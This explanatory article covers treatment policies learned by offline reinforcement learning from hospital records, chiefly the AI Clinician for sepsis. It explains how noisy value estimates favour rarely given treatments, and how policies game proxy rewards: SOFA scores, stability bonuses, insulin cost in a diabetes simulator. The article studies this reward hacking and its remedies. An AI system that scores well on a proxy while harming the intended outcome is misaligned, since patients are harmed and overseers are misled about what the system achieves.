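# Reward hacking and distributional shift in treatment policies learned from patient records, and why medical guidelines are hard to enforce on them

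## How a treatment policy is learned from hospital records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns a rule for making a series of decisions, guided by a numerical reward for how the series turns out. The computer usually learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it instead derives the best rule it can from a fixed set of records of other people's decisions and their outcomes. In medicine, the records are hospital charts and the decisions are treatments. The resulting rule, called a policy, gives a treatment, or probabilities over several treatments, for each condition a patient may be in.

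Research teams have built such policies for sepsis, mechanical ventilation and insulin dosing, where a clinician has to make repeated decisions and learns only later whether the patient did well. The weak point is the estimated reward, because the computer picks the treatment with the highest estimate whether or not that estimate is right, and the estimates are least accurate for treatments that clinicians rarely gave. Developers therefore add rules from medical guidelines to keep the policy within accepted practice, but it is not simple to write those rules down or to enforce them.

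### Sepsis and the AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening failure of the organs that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. Clinicians treat the infection and give fluid through a vein to support the circulation. If blood pressure stays too low, they add a vasopressor, a drug such as norepinephrine that narrows the blood vessels to raise the pressure. They guide treatment by the mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) describes the traditional approach, which is to aim for more than 65 mmHg, give fluid until it brings no further improvement (usually at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight), and then start vasopressors. More than 40% of patients who reach that last stage, septic shock, die in hospital.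 Specialists still disagree about the right balance between fluid and vasopressors.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues tried to find a better balance from data. Their system, the AI Clinician, is the best-known treatment policy of this kind, and *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to computer advice, later used its model. They trained it on data from MIMIC-III (the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), an open, anonymised database of 61,532 intensive-care admissions to one Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. Other researchers soon used the same sepsis data, so much of the literature reflects one hospital's habits of treatment and record-keeping.

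The team selected 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis. For each admission, they extracted 48 variables, such as age, vital signs, laboratory values and fluids received, over up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, and condensed them into four-hour steps. They used 80% of the admissions for training and the rest to choose among 500 candidate models. They then tested the chosen model on 79,073 admissions from other American hospitals.

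The AI Clinician's four-hour time step is long for intensive care. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the system from its published code and point out in *Trajectory Inspection* that the effect of a vasopressor shows within half an hour. In a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) conceded that the step was coarse but defended it as a compromise with how often hospitals record their data.

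### States, treatments and rewards

The mathematical framework is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward and a discount factor.

A **state** is the summary of the patient's condition used to make a decision. Because 48 variables can combine in too many ways to treat each combination separately, the AI Clinician team used a clustering algorithm to sort the four-hour steps into 750 groups in which patients were in similar condition. Each group is one state. With more than 1,000 groups, many would have been nearly empty. Two more states, death and discharge, end the patient's course.

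An **action** is a treatment choice. For each four-hour step, the team took the total volume of intravenous fluid and the highest vasopressor dose, and divided each into five levels. One level is no dose, and the other four each cover a quarter of the nonzero doses that clinicians had given. Combining the five fluid levels with the five vasopressor levels gives 25 possible actions.

The **transition** probabilities, T(s′ | s, a), give the chance that a patient in state s who receives treatment a will be in state s′ four hours later. The team estimated them by counting how often each transition occurred in the records. In a Markov process, the next state depends only on the present state and treatment, which is not quite true of real patients. Habli and colleagues observe that a system that ignores earlier states could recommend sudden jumps in vasopressor dose that go against usual practice.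 Later researchers tried to remove this hazard by retraining the system.

The **reward** in the AI Clinician is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient has died. Nothing else affects the reward, including blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues defend this choice by citing earlier trials, which had shown that improving a short-term measurement can worsen long-term survival. They add that experienced clinicians warn juniors that "making the numbers look good" may not be the best treatment.

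The **discount factor**, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they come. The AI Clinician uses 0.99, so its 100-point reward for survival is worth 100 × 0.99¹⁴, or about 87 points, when it is 14 steps away. The policy therefore gives late deaths nearly as much weight as early ones.

The **Q-value**, Q(s, a), is the expected total of future discounted reward if the patient in state s receives treatment a now and the policy decides every later treatment. If the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, and we ignore the mild discount, a patient whose chance of survival is p has an expected reward of 100p − 100(1 − p). A Q-value of 60 therefore corresponds to an 80% chance of survival, and a Q-value of 0 to 50%. Once the Q-values are known, the policy is to give the treatment with the highest Q-value in each state.

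The standard way to learn Q-values from individual records is an algorithm called Q-learning. It starts with arbitrary values and goes through the recorded steps one at a time. Each step consists of a state s, a treatment a, a reward r and the next state s′, and the algorithm makes this correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over all treatments a′ available in the next state, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the current estimate for a treatment is 40, the patient moves to a state whose best treatment has an estimate of 60, and no reward arrives yet. The target is then 0.99 × 60 = 59.4. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises by a tenth of the gap, from 40 to about 41.9. Over many passes, these updates carry the rewards at the end of each patient's course back to earlier decisions. But because the target uses the largest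 estimate available in the next state, if 60 is too high, the error also spreads to the estimates for earlier decisions.

The AI Clinician's policy was computed by policy iteration, a method closely related to Q-learning. Starting from a random policy, the computer calculated the value of every state from the counted transition probabilities, switched each state to its highest-valued treatment, and repeated the two steps until the policy stopped changing. Unlike Q-learning, which looks for the same highest-valued treatments, policy iteration needs an explicit model of how patients move between states. On average, the finished policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians had given. Patients in the test hospitals received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy.

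### Learning without trying

Ordinary reinforcement learning would try doses on patients while the policy was still poor, and many of those doses would be bad. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this "prohibitively dangerous" in health care, where clinicians would hesitate to use even a fully trained policy and would not consider using a partly trained one. Most reinforcement learning in health care is offline for this reason, as Zhao (2026) confirms in a survey of the field, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*.

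Learning only from existing records removes the chance to correct an estimate by trying the treatment. If the estimate for a large vasopressor dose in mildly ill patients were far too high, a system that learned by trial would give the dose, the patients would do badly, and the estimate would fall. In offline learning, nobody gives the dose, so no new outcome contradicts the estimate and the policy keeps its preference for the treatment. Levine and colleagues add that such errors accumulate from one round of training to the next.

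The underlying problem is **distributional shift**, the difference between the states and treatments in the records and those that the learned policy would produce. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the difference between the learned policy and the behaviour policy, which is the choices clinicians made. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) stresses the consequence that the value of combinations absent from the data is hard to estimate. Some shift is unavoidable, because a policy that never departed from recorded practice could not improve on it. But the policy still needs to stay within the data support, meaning the combinations of state and treatment that occur often enough in the records for their effect to be estimated. Combinations outside the data support are out-of-distribution.

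When a policy chooses treatments that differ from those in the records, the patients' states change too, since an unfamiliar dose can put a patient in a condition that few recorded patients were ever in. Levine and colleagues use a known theorem to show how quickly mistakes can accumulate. Suppose an expert labels every recorded state with the correct treatment, and a policy trained to copy the labels errs in a small fraction ε of such states. Over a course of H decisions, the best available upper bound on the number of mistakes grows with H²ε, because one error can lead into unfamiliar states where further errors follow. If the expert could also label the states that the policy itself reaches, the bound would grow only with Hε. For a 72-hour course with a decision every four hours, H is 18, so the two differ by a factor of 18. Both bounds assume correct labels, which hospital records do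 not supply.

The AI Clinician team knew of the danger, so they excluded transitions that appeared fewer than five times and limited the policy to treatments that clinicians had chosen relatively often. Komorowski and colleagues report that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, they had chosen it 5% of the time or less, and Ji and colleagues found suspect recommendations among the treatments chosen least often.

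### Reward hacking and where the errors come from

**Reward hacking** means scoring well on the stated or estimated reward without achieving the outcome that the reward stands for. The term implies no intent, since the computer only searches for the largest number. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision. They use the term only when the designer wrote down the wrong objective, so that harm would follow even with perfect learning and unlimited data. They place bad decisions that come from poor data or an inadequate model, under a correct objective, in a separate category that includes distributional shift.

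The boundary between reward hacking and distributional shift is less sharp for policies learned from records. The computer maximises an estimate of survival rather than survival itself, and it can exploit an error in that estimate just as it can exploit a badly written reward.

Careful wording of the reward cannot eliminate reward hacking altogether. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a substitute reward unhackable if raising the expected score on it can never lower the score on the true one. They proved that, when every possible policy is allowed, two reward functions that rank policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, and therefore useless as a guide. Because the proof depends on every policy being allowed, it is one argument for restricting the policies as well as improving the reward.

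In practice a high score and a good outcome for the patient come apart for different reasons, and it pays to keep them separate.

*The reward may omit something.* The AI Clinician's reward does not distinguish a patient who recovers fully from one who survives with ruined kidneys. Zhao notes that a policy can exploit such a gap and still be mathematically optimal. More data would not fix this, because the computer is already doing what the reward specifies.

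*The model or the value estimate may be wrong.* The AI Clinician has 750 states and 25 treatments, which give 18,750 combinations. Its training set held 13,666 admissions averaging about 14 steps each. That is just under 200,000 recorded steps, or roughly ten per combination if clinicians had spread their choices evenly. In practice, common treatments have hundreds of examples and unusual ones only a handful, so a few patients who survive by chance can make a bad dose look good. More records help if they include the treatment in question.

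*The records may misstate what happened.* Zhao points out that an entry may show that a doctor ordered a drug without showing that the patient received it. Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 different free-text labels for prescriptions of a single drug, norepinephrine, in the database used for testing. Other facts are never recorded, including some of the fluid that patients lose. Habli and colleagues describe how a system could then recommend more fluid when a clinician at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. A policy with a sensible reward and ample data can still go wrong in this way, and keeping it close to recorded treatment does not fix the problem if the record is false.

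### Why developers turn to guidelines

A clinical guideline is a professional body's recommendations for treating a condition, based on trials and expert judgement. The best-known guidelines for sepsis come from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which recommended a blood pressure target of 65 mmHg when the AI Clinician appeared. Guidelines appeal to developers because they draw on evidence from outside the database. When the records hold only six examples of a treatment, a guideline may be based on trials with thousands of patients. Clinicians also already know the guidelines, so few will use a policy that breaks them without a reason.

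The AI Clinician was built because the guidelines leave so much open. Komorowski and colleagues write that decades of research had not settled how much fluid an individual patient needs, who needs vasopressors and when, or which targets to aim for. Trials comparing different blood pressure targets had found no difference in mortality. A rule that set a blood pressure target of 65 mmHg for every patient would therefore forbid some of the individual treatment that the system was meant to discover.

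For a 70-kilogram patient, 30 millilitres per kilogram is 2,100 millilitres of fluid. The highest fluid band in the AI Clinician's grid begins at 530 millilitres per four hours, so the model treats 600 and 2,100 millilitres as the same action. No rule written on that grid can therefore require one and forbid the other.

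## Why the learner prefers treatments that were rarely given

In any one state, clinicians gave most of the AI Clinician's 25 treatments to only a few patients, so many of its Q-values are rough estimates. Some are too low and others too high, and across all treatments the errors roughly cancel. But the learner, meaning the algorithm that derives the policy, picks the treatment with the highest estimate in each state. The policy therefore tends to recommend treatments whose estimates are too high, and the estimates that are too low no longer offset them.

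### Picking the highest of many noisy estimates

Suppose a patient can receive any of eleven treatments, each with an 80% chance of survival. Suppose also that this is the last decision before the outcome, so each estimate depends only on how many recorded patients survived. Under the AI Clinician's reward, the true Q-value of every treatment is then 60.

Clinicians gave one of these treatments to 161 patients. About 129 of them survived, and the estimate is close to 60. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result, is about 3 percentage points of survival.

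Clinicians tried each of the other ten treatments on six patients, so each estimated survival rate has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The probability that all six patients survive is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, so the probability that this happens for at least one of the ten treatments is about 1 − 0.74¹⁰, or 0.95. Such a treatment gets an estimated Q-value of 100, the highest possible. The common treatment could match it only if all 161 of its patients survived, which practically never happens. The learner therefore picks a treatment given to six patients over one given to 161, and overestimates the chosen treatment's value by 40 points.

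The learner's choice harms no patients in this example, because all the treatments are equally good. But it makes much the same choice when the rare treatments are worse. If their true survival rate is only 60%, each still has a 23% chance of showing at least five survivors out of six, which beats a common treatment with a recorded survival of 80%. The chance that at least one of the ten rare treatments does this is 93%, so the learner would usually recommend a treatment with twice the death rate of the common one.

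The general result is an inequality:

E[ max Q̂(s, a) ] ≥ max Q(s, a)

Q̂ is the estimate, Q is the true value, both maximums run over the treatments a, and E is the average over all the sets of records that chance could have produced. The highest estimate is too high on average, even if each estimate is right on average. The excess tends to grow with the noise in the estimates and with the number of treatments. The chance that at least one rare treatment has a perfect record is 95% with ten such treatments, but would be 26% with only one. Dividing doses into finer levels therefore tends to increase the excess, because it creates more treatments with fewer patients for each.

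Researchers have long known about this bias, and the double deep Q-network, the algorithm most treatment studies use, partly corrects it. As Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) explain in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, one neural network picks the best treatment in the next state and another estimates that treatment's value, so an overestimate caused by chance in one need not appear in the other. But the second network is an older copy of the first and both learn from the same records, so if six patients happened to survive, those six affect both networks' estimates.

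Neural networks also add a source of error that the AI Clinician's table of counts did not have. A network produces a number for every treatment in every state, including combinations that nobody tried and that a table could leave blank. For those combinations, the network extrapolates from other patients and other doses.

### How the error reaches earlier decisions

An overestimate also spreads to earlier decisions through the Q-learning target, and it can make the policy choose badly there too.

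Suppose that one lucky treatment in the example's state, B, has an estimated value of 100 when its true value is 60. Four hours earlier, the patient is in state A, where treatment X sends half of patients to B and the other half to a state whose value the learner has correctly estimated at 60. With γ at 0.99, the average target for X is 0.99 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60) = 79.2, when it should be 0.99 × 60 = 59.4.

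Suppose another treatment in state A, Y, has a true value of 70, which the learner estimates correctly. The policy picks X because X's estimated value of 79.2 is higher, although Y would save about five more patients in every hundred. This can happen even if clinicians gave X to hundreds of patients in state A and the learner accurately estimated which state came next. The error is in the estimated value of the next state, so checking how often clinicians used X in state A would not reveal it.

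The same step repeats for earlier states. A treatment that always leads to A gets a target of 0.99 × 79.2, or about 78.4, so the discount factor removes very little of the error. The error is usually diluted because most treatments lead to many different states, only some of which have inflated values. But taking the maximum counteracts this dilution, since at every step it favours the treatments that lead to inflated states. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) describes the result as permanent overestimation, since no trial ever corrects it.

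### Into states that few patients were ever in

Once a hospital follows the policy, errors in its estimates also change which states patients reach. Suppose a policy makes the clinicians' choice 90% of the time, independently at each step. It would match them on all 18 decisions of a 72-hour course for only 15% of patients. At 70% agreement, it would do so for about one patient in 600. The other patients would be treated differently at least once, and some would end up in conditions that the records hardly cover. The estimates are worse for those conditions, so the next choice is more likely to be wrong too, and mistakes accumulate as in Levine and colleagues' bound.

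The AI Clinician cannot flag a patient who is unlike those in its training data. It assigns every patient to the nearest of its 750 groups, however far away that group is. If a mildly ill patient receives a large vasopressor dose, the nearest group may consist of patients who needed that dose because they were in shock, and the model then predicts the mildly ill patient's course from theirs.

A learner can also overtreat patients when it doesn't know what they have already received. A dose that helps for an hour can do harm if it is repeated for a day, since fluid collects in the lungs and vasopressors strain the heart and vessels. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) trained double deep Q-networks on 7,956 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with one decision per hour. When they left past treatment out of the patient's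 state, the policy recommended a vasopressor at every time point, while clinicians had given one at only 16% of them. The omission also raised the average recommended dose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 for vasopressors and 1.7 to 3.1 for fluids. Restoring treatment history made the policy much less aggressive, but it still recommended vasopressors at 60% of time points.

### Inspecting the AI Clinician's recommendations

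In 2020, Ji and colleagues published the most detailed look at these errors in a real policy. Using their rebuilt version of the AI Clinician and 20,090 admissions from MIMIC-III, they searched for recommendations that seemed suspicious, looking for states where the policy recommended far more aggressive treatment than clinicians usually gave and for patients whose predicted outcome was far better than the real one. For each patient they chose, they simulated five courses under the policy with the learned model and compared these with the doctors' notes.

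In 15 states, the policy recommended a treatment that clinicians had chosen at most 1% of the time. In one of these states, which occurred 632 times in the training data, patients had mostly normal measurements apart from a slightly raised white blood cell count. The clinicians' most common choice, made 161 times, was no vasopressor and about 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours, roughly enough to keep a drip line open. The policy recommended 848 millilitres of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, a combination clinicians had chosen six times.

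All six patients who received the aggressive treatment survived, compared with 148 of the 161 (92%) who received the common treatment. The learner compared 100% with 92% and ignored the number of patients behind each rate. If the aggressive treatment also had a true survival rate of 92%, all six patients would survive 60% of the time. Even with a true survival rate of 70%, all six would survive 12% of the time.

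The AI Clinician's threshold of five examples did not exclude this recommendation, which had one patient more than the minimum. A higher threshold would help, but the error shrinks slowly as the number of patients grows. If true survival is 80%, going from five patients to fifty reduces the standard error from 18 percentage points to 6. A threshold of fifty would also remove most treatments other than common practice, because the AI Clinician had only about ten recorded steps per combination.

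One patient who passed through this state had come to intensive care after heart bypass surgery. About 12 hours into her stay, X-rays showed signs of fluid in her lungs, but she was recovering well, and clinicians had nearly stopped both fluid and vasopressors by the 20th hour. At that point the policy would have restarted both at higher doses, which would probably have put more fluid in her lungs. She actually went home in good condition five days after the operation.

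Ji and colleagues had looked for extreme cases, and they acknowledge that single patients do not prove the model wrong. They therefore also examined the 100 states in which clinicians had most rarely chosen the recommended treatment. Together, these states account for 26% of all recorded steps.

| In the 100 states | Policy's recommendation | Clinicians' commonest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recorded decisions | 1.5% | 35.7% |
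| Average number of examples per state | 6.4 | 154.5 |
| States in which it includes a vasopressor | 87 | 1 |

In 49 of the 100 states, the policy recommended a vasopressor dose in the upper half of the doses that clinicians used. Of the 25 treatments in the grid, 20 include a vasopressor and ten include a dose in the upper half, so random choice would lead to a vasopressor in about 80 of 100 states and a large dose in about 40. This comparison is rough, because the five-patient threshold removes some treatments. But the policy's choices look much like what noise alone would produce in states where clinicians hardly ever use the drug, so they are weak evidence that patients with sepsis need more vasopressor than they get.

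### Discharge on a vasopressor

Small samples don't explain some of the errors that Ji and colleagues found. In two of the five simulated courses for the bypass patient, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor. Clinicians first wean a patient off the drug, then monitor them for a while before discharge. Of all the simulated courses that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% ended with the patient still on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9% in the training data.

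This happens partly because the AI Clinician records only the highest vasopressor dose in each four-hour step, so a patient who came off the drug in the first hour and was discharged in the fourth appears to have been discharged while receiving it. Such cases are uncommon in the records, but the policy favours them because they end in survival. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) found that policies with shorter steps, of one or two hours, had the best overall performance and stability.

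The code also cuts every patient's record after 20 steps and adds an artificial final transition to survival or death, depending on whether the patient was alive at 90 days. A patient who is still critically ill at step 20 but eventually recovers therefore appears to go straight from critical illness to discharge. Because a Markov model does not track how long a patient has been in hospital, it spreads these endings over the whole stay. If 100 of the 1,000 visits to a state fall on the 20th step, the model assigns at least a 10% chance that the stay will end within four hours, even for someone who has just arrived.

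To check that the model caused this bias, Ji and colleagues simulated patients under the clinicians' own choices instead of the policy's. The simulated stays should then have matched the real ones in length, but too many ended early. More patient records would not fix this error, because the same code would process them. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of learned patient simulators, notes that simulators avoid unsafe experiments on patients but can amplify bias if they are wrong.

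### The same preference in later policies

For mildly ill patients, the rare treatments are mostly aggressive ones. Nearly all of the sickest patients receive intensive treatment, so for them it is rare to do little. A learner that favours rare treatments is therefore likely to overtreat mildly ill patients and undertreat the sickest.

Lu and colleagues found this pattern even after including treatment history. For patients with SOFA scores below 5 (the score rises as more organs fail), their policies were five to seven times as likely as clinicians to give vasopressors. For the sickest patients, the policies rarely gave the maximum doses of fluid and vasopressor that clinicians commonly gave. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) had already reported a tendency to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high scores. Many of these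 patients die despite intensive treatment, so its estimated value is low, and the records contain almost no untreated patients to show that doing nothing is worse. According to *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), Jeter and colleagues gave a similar explanation in 2019: in severely ill patients, the common treatments have consistently low rewards, while some rare ones have high but noisy estimates.

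Lu and colleagues also retrained the same network from different random starting points. The policies had similar estimated values but differed considerably in how much vasopressor they recommended. The records evidently do not determine a single best policy, so the one a hospital would get depends on chance during training.

The preference persists in policies from 2025 and 2026 when developers do nothing to restrain it. Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, studied 78 children on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Every hour, the policy could recommend an increase, a decrease or no change for each of four settings. An unrestricted version of fitted Q-iteration, a relative of Q-learning, reached the highest estimated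 value but disagreed with the clinicians in 68% of cases, close to the 67% expected from picking one of the three options at random. When the team allowed the policy to depart from clinicians only where the records held enough examples, disagreement fell to 20%. A model that imitated clinicians disagreed in 6% of cases. The estimated value also fell with the restriction, but maximisation tends to inflate estimates based on so few patients.

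Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, show how much the final choice of treatment matters by itself. They trained their value estimates with a method that never takes a maximum over treatments absent from the records, so overestimates could not spread backwards as described above. On 500 test patients, they then compared choosing the highest-valued of all 25 treatments with choosing the highest-valued of eight candidates proposed by a model trained to imitate clinicians.

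For every recorded decision, they divided the policy's probability of making the clinician's choice by the estimated probability that a clinician would make it, and limited the ratio to between one-twentieth and 20. When the policy could choose from all 25 treatments, 92% of the ratios fell outside this range, which means that the policy departed from the clinicians nearly everywhere. With eight candidate treatments, 47% or 48% did. The policy that could choose from all 25 also had a lower estimated value, at 0.684 on a scale from −1 to 1, against 0.685 to 0.769 for three versions that used candidates.

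*From Black Box to Bedside* (2025) reports a similar result for deep Q-networks trained on MIMIC-III. Adding a term that rewards imitating clinicians raised agreement with them from 23% to 91% without lowering the policy's estimated value. In both studies, most departures from clinical practice did not measurably improve even that estimate.

### When the rare treatment may be the better one

A rarely given treatment is not necessarily bad. Nambiar and colleagues point out that clinicians often choose a worse treatment for reasons unrelated to its merits, such as lack of time, limited experience, poor communication or the patient's wishes. When trials conflict, nobody may know which treatment is best. Poor choices can then outnumber good ones in the records, and an algorithm that heavily penalises unusual treatments would learn to repeat the poor ones.

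A rarely given treatment can have the same record whether it works or its patients were lucky. An excellent treatment would be expected to produce six survivors out of six, but an ordinary one is also quite likely to. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 550 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in survival from 92% to 96%. Few unusual treatments have nearly that many examples in a single patient state.

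Larger databases would reduce the noise, but they would not reveal why clinicians chose the treatment. As Zhao notes, the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that the record only partly captures, and the same can be true of patients who look well in the record. Ji and colleagues suspect that the AI Clinician knew too little about context such as recent surgery. The six patients who received 848 millilitres of fluid and a vasopressor could have been recovering from operations, after which brief support of this kind is routine and nearly everyone survives. The treatment would then have been right for them but wrong for most others in the same state, and the learner would be just as misled if it had records of six hundred such patients.

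A trial avoids this problem by assigning the treatment at random, which offline learning cannot do. But a developer can show the clinician how little evidence there is. The system in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) offers several treatments instead of one, estimates its confidence in them and marks those that clinicians rarely gave. The clinician can then consider whether there was a good reason they were rarely given.

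## Rewards and records that misstate what helps the patient

Adding more records reduces the effect of chance, but it cannot correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. It also cannot supply a clinician's reasons for a choice if the clinician never wrote them down.

### What a policy can gain from each reward

Hospital records contain no direct measure of a patient's welfare, so developers reward a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually rises and falls with it. Developers disagree about which proxy to use. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that other sepsis studies, unlike the AI Clinician, include clinical risk scores in the reward, with varying weights. In more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data, they found that the results changed considerably with the reward and the evaluation method, and that choosing treatments at random sometimes scored higher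 than a learned policy. Zhao argues that if a small change in the reward produces a very different policy, the study "has discovered a specification problem" rather than the best treatment.

Mortality comes closest to what patients care about, but every study has to stop counting deaths at some point. The AI Clinician's reward depends on survival to 90 days, so a patient who dies on day 91 counts as a complete success. Most of the 90 days also fall outside the 72 hours in which the policy sets doses, and *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review, notes that such outcomes depend partly on factors outside medical care, such as socioeconomic status. Luo and colleagues instead counted deaths in hospital, to tie the outcome more closely to the treatment. A policy could then earn more reward if dying patients left hospital sooner, although the study did not observe this.

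Organ failure scores give feedback every few hours, but the SOFA score counts some treatments as evidence of organ failure. A patient receiving more than 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute gets four points for circulation, while one with a mean arterial pressure below 70 mmHg and no vasopressor gets only one. If a policy is rewarded for lowering the score, stopping the drug earns it three points at once, even if the patient's blood pressure then drops to 50 mmHg.

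Rewarding a stable condition can favour a longer stay in intensive care over an earlier discharge. Suppose a patient earns 1 point for every four-hour step in a stable condition and 10 points for leaving intensive care alive. Leaving after 6 steps earns 16 points, while leaving after 18 earns 28. *medR* (2026) reports signs of this behaviour in policies learned from records of ventilation and kidney replacement therapy. Policies trained with stability bonuses often did well on a survival objective but very poorly on another, which the paper attributes to keeping patients safe without improving their condition. The paper instead rewards change, so that each step earns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ scores the patient's condition before (s) and after (s′) the step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a patient who stays at a score of 5 then earns −0.05 per step instead of a bonus. Among the cases from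 hospital data, this is the closest to demonstrated exploitation of a reward, but the evidence consists of estimates from records, and no patient was treated under the policies.

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, and a falling level often means that the patient is recovering. Extra fluid can lower it by improving the circulation and diluting the blood, so a policy could earn reward by giving fluid to a patient whose lungs are already filling. This too is only a plausible risk. However, the trials that Komorowski and colleagues cite in defence of their reward showed a similar gap between measurements and patient outcomes for blood pressure, urine output and oxygenation. In the oxygenation trial, published in 2000, patients given smaller breaths by the ventilator had lower oxygen levels at first than those given larger breaths, but fewer of them died.

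A reward for short stays can encourage premature discharge, as Zhao notes. It also favours early death, because a patient who dies on the first day has a very short stay. Developers can avoid rewarding early death by counting death as the worst result, as the usual definition of ventilator-free days does. The reward would still favour premature discharge, and a model that predicts survival for patients discharged while on a vasopressor, as the rebuilt AI Clinician did, would hide the harm.

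For insulin dosing, a common measure is the share of time that blood glucose stays in a target range, usually 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre. It counts a reading of 65, which a snack can correct, the same as a reading of 35, which can cause a seizure. If glucose is read every five minutes, or 288 times a day, a policy that raised time in range from 70% to 80% would score higher even if it also produced three readings of 35 every day.

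### Insulin cost and health in simulated patients

The clearest demonstrations of a policy exploiting a medical reward come from a simulator of type 1 diabetes, although they use rewards other than time in range. Every five minutes, the policy receives the simulated patient's recent glucose levels and sets an insulin dose. The policy learns online by trying doses on the simulated patient, so gaps in old records cannot explain the failures.

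Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, rewarded a treatment policy for lowering a medical index of glucose risk and left out the cost of treatment. They defined the true objective as the total bill for a patient who pays for both insulin and emergency visits. Larger neural networks lowered the risk further than smaller ones but gave more insulin, and the total bill rose. They assumed $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger networks must have used more extra insulin than that for each additional visit they avoided.

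Many clinicians would accept that bill for a healthier patient, so the harm is mild. The case still matters because a more capable learner did better on the stated reward and worse on the intended one. Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, glucose control and a video game, and the true reward fell in five of them. It fell suddenly as the networks grew in four of the five, and the exception was glucose control.

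Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reversed the roles by rewarding low spending on insulin and treating the patient's health as the true objective. For comparison, they used a base policy that imitated a standard insulin controller.

| How the team obtained the policy | Health score, in thousands (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Trained on health itself | −43.4 |
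| Trained on cost, with doses and glucose levels kept close to the base policy's | −47.6 |
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on cost, with only doses kept close | −74.8 |
| Trained on cost without restriction | −599.0 |

The unrestricted policy saved money but harmed the patient's health, and it scored about eight times worse than the base policy. Insulin cost was a plausible stand-in for health under the base policy, where low cost and good health were positively correlated. This was probably because the controller gives more insulin when glucose is high, so low spending usually indicates a healthy glucose level. The correlation broke down once the unrestricted policy cut insulin to save money.

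Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on this pattern. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward over the states and treatments that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on that proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. Far more rewards can meet this correlation requirement than can meet Skalse and colleagues' requirement that raising the proxy reward never lower the true reward.

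To prevent reward hacking, they maximise

J(π, R̃) − λ √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base), with λ = σ √(1 − r²)

Here J(π, R̃) is the policy's expected proxy reward, and χ² measures how much the states and treatments the policy produces differ from the base policy's. The correlation between the two rewards is r, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. The penalty grows as the correlation weakens, with √(1 − r²) rising from 0.14 when r is 0.99 to 0.6 when r is 0.8. The team proved that the true reward improves if the proxy reward improves by more than the penalty and the policy stays among states and treatments that the base policy sometimes produces.

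Keeping only the doses close did not help, because a slightly smaller dose every five minutes adds up and glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that almost none of the penalties based only on differences in treatment choice can guarantee an improvement. This is awkward for hospital data, because researchers can run a policy in a simulator to find out which glucose levels it produces, but can only estimate those levels from old records. They left offline methods to future work.

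Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, obtained better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method on the same simulator. They trained the policy against the worst reward that still had the assumed correlation with the proxy. They also have a version that combines several features of the task into one reward, but they did not apply it to glucose, partly because choosing the features requires knowing what clinicians intend.

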